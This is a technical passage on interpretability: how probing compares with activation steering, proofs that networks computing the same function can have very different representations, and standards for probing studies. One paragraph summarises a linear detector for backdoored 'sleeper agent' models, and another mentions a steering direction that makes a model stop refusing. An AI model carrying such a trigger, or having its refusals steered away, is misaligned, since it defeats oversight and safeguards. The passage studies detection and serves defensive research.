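The direction $v$ may be a probe's weight vector or the difference between the average hidden states for two behaviours, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. In the studies of sentiment and toxic language that Lee and colleagues review, probe accuracy and the effect of steering both peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the final ones. The two measures can therefore peak at roughly the same depth, but this doesn't show that the best layer for probing is also the best for steering, since a broad peak may cover many layers and the studies concern only a few properties.

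Even at the right layer, a probe may give the wrong direction for steering. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that puts a large weight on a signal containing only noise, because that signal helps cancel noise in others. For example, if the hidden state is $(s+n,\;n)$, where $s=\pm1$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated noise, the best probe has weights $(1,-1)$, since $(s+n)-n=s$. But the average hidden states for $s=+1$ and $s=-1$ differ by $(2,0)$. Steering along the difference in averages changes only the first coordinate, while steering along the probe's weights also changes the second, which contains only noise.

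Researchers often search for a layer by testing the intervention itself. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, searched over layers and token positions for the direction that most effectively made a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Success in such a search is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. But the same direction may also change other features or fail on different prompts, so steering alone does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour.

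### The same function from different representations

These experiments leave open whether the function that a network computes at least constrains what its layers represent. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this exactly for linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, and its hidden state is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

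$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

so one can change the hidden state with $Q$ and leave the output exactly as it was.

The table compares three hidden states that allow a network to return the first of its two inputs. It uses the input pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the correct output for both is 1.

| Hidden state | For (1, 1) | For (1, −1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,\,0.1x_2)$ | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |
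| $(x_1,\,x_2)$ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| $(x_1,\,10x_2)$ | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 |

The similarity ranges from almost 1 to almost −1 across networks that compute the same function. Scores such as CKA, which compare tables of similarities, can therefore differ between such networks. A newly trained linear probe is less sensitive to this rescaling and, without regularisation, would recover $x_2$ perfectly from all three networks. But a fourth network with the hidden state $(x_1,\,0)$ also returns $x_1$, and no probe can recover $x_2$ from it. Probe accuracy for $x_2$ can therefore be perfect or at chance in networks with the same output.

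Braun and colleagues characterise all the weights that minimise the training error. In many of these solutions, the hidden representation can be almost anything, and the researchers chose one in which the hidden states of the training items form the outline of an elephant. Neither better generalisation nor robustness to input noise rules out such arbitrary representations. Robustness to noise in the weights does rule them out, because the solutions that minimise the expected error under weight noise all have the same similarities between hidden states, fixed by the training data.

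The proofs cover only these linear networks, but in simulations Braun's group also rearranged the hidden states of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants while keeping its predicted class for every training image. The existence of such solutions doesn't show that ordinary training finds them. Training may favour small weights, which would make representations less arbitrary. Similarity scores can therefore still be useful, but the proofs show that inferring a shared function from a shared representation needs an extra assumption about how the networks were trained.

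### When probing is the right tool

For some purposes, it matters only what can be decoded from hidden states, not whether the model uses it. An auditor may need to know whether someone could extract a person's sex or health from them, and a monitor only has to detect a state reliably. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. The detector uses the difference between hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It detected triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and ordinary inputs were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result is still a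 sound test of detection in those models, but this separation makes it less informative about the mechanism, and a backdoor that develops in another way may be harder to detect.

Researchers can also use probes to decide where to intervene. Probes take little compute compared with causal experiments, so researchers can test many layers and properties, then apply removal or patching to the few that look promising. In vision-language models, probes at several stages helped show whether an answer was missing from the output position or present there but unused.

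A good probing study chooses the property, the layer, the token or patch average, and the data in advance, and tests the probe on examples that differ from the training examples in the relevant way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that decoding "cat" and "dog" from new measurements of the same two pictures shows only that the pictures produce different responses. To support a claim about the categories, the decoder has to work on pictures of other cats and dogs. The study should also compare its result with those from an untrained network and a control for the likely shortcut, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

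Suppose a probe study of deep alignment in SiT met these standards, used the null label and measured every network at layer 16. Higher accuracy in the network aligned at layer 16 would then support the claim that deeper alignment makes the class more linearly decodable from noisy images at that layer. To test whether the later layers use this change, one could patch a coarse class distinction at layer 16 and measure how far the predicted velocity moves in the expected direction. If it hardly moves, the extra decodability is probably a by-product of alignment. If it moves a lot, the generator uses the information, and its worse images must come from something else that deep alignment changed or from how the last eight layers use their input.
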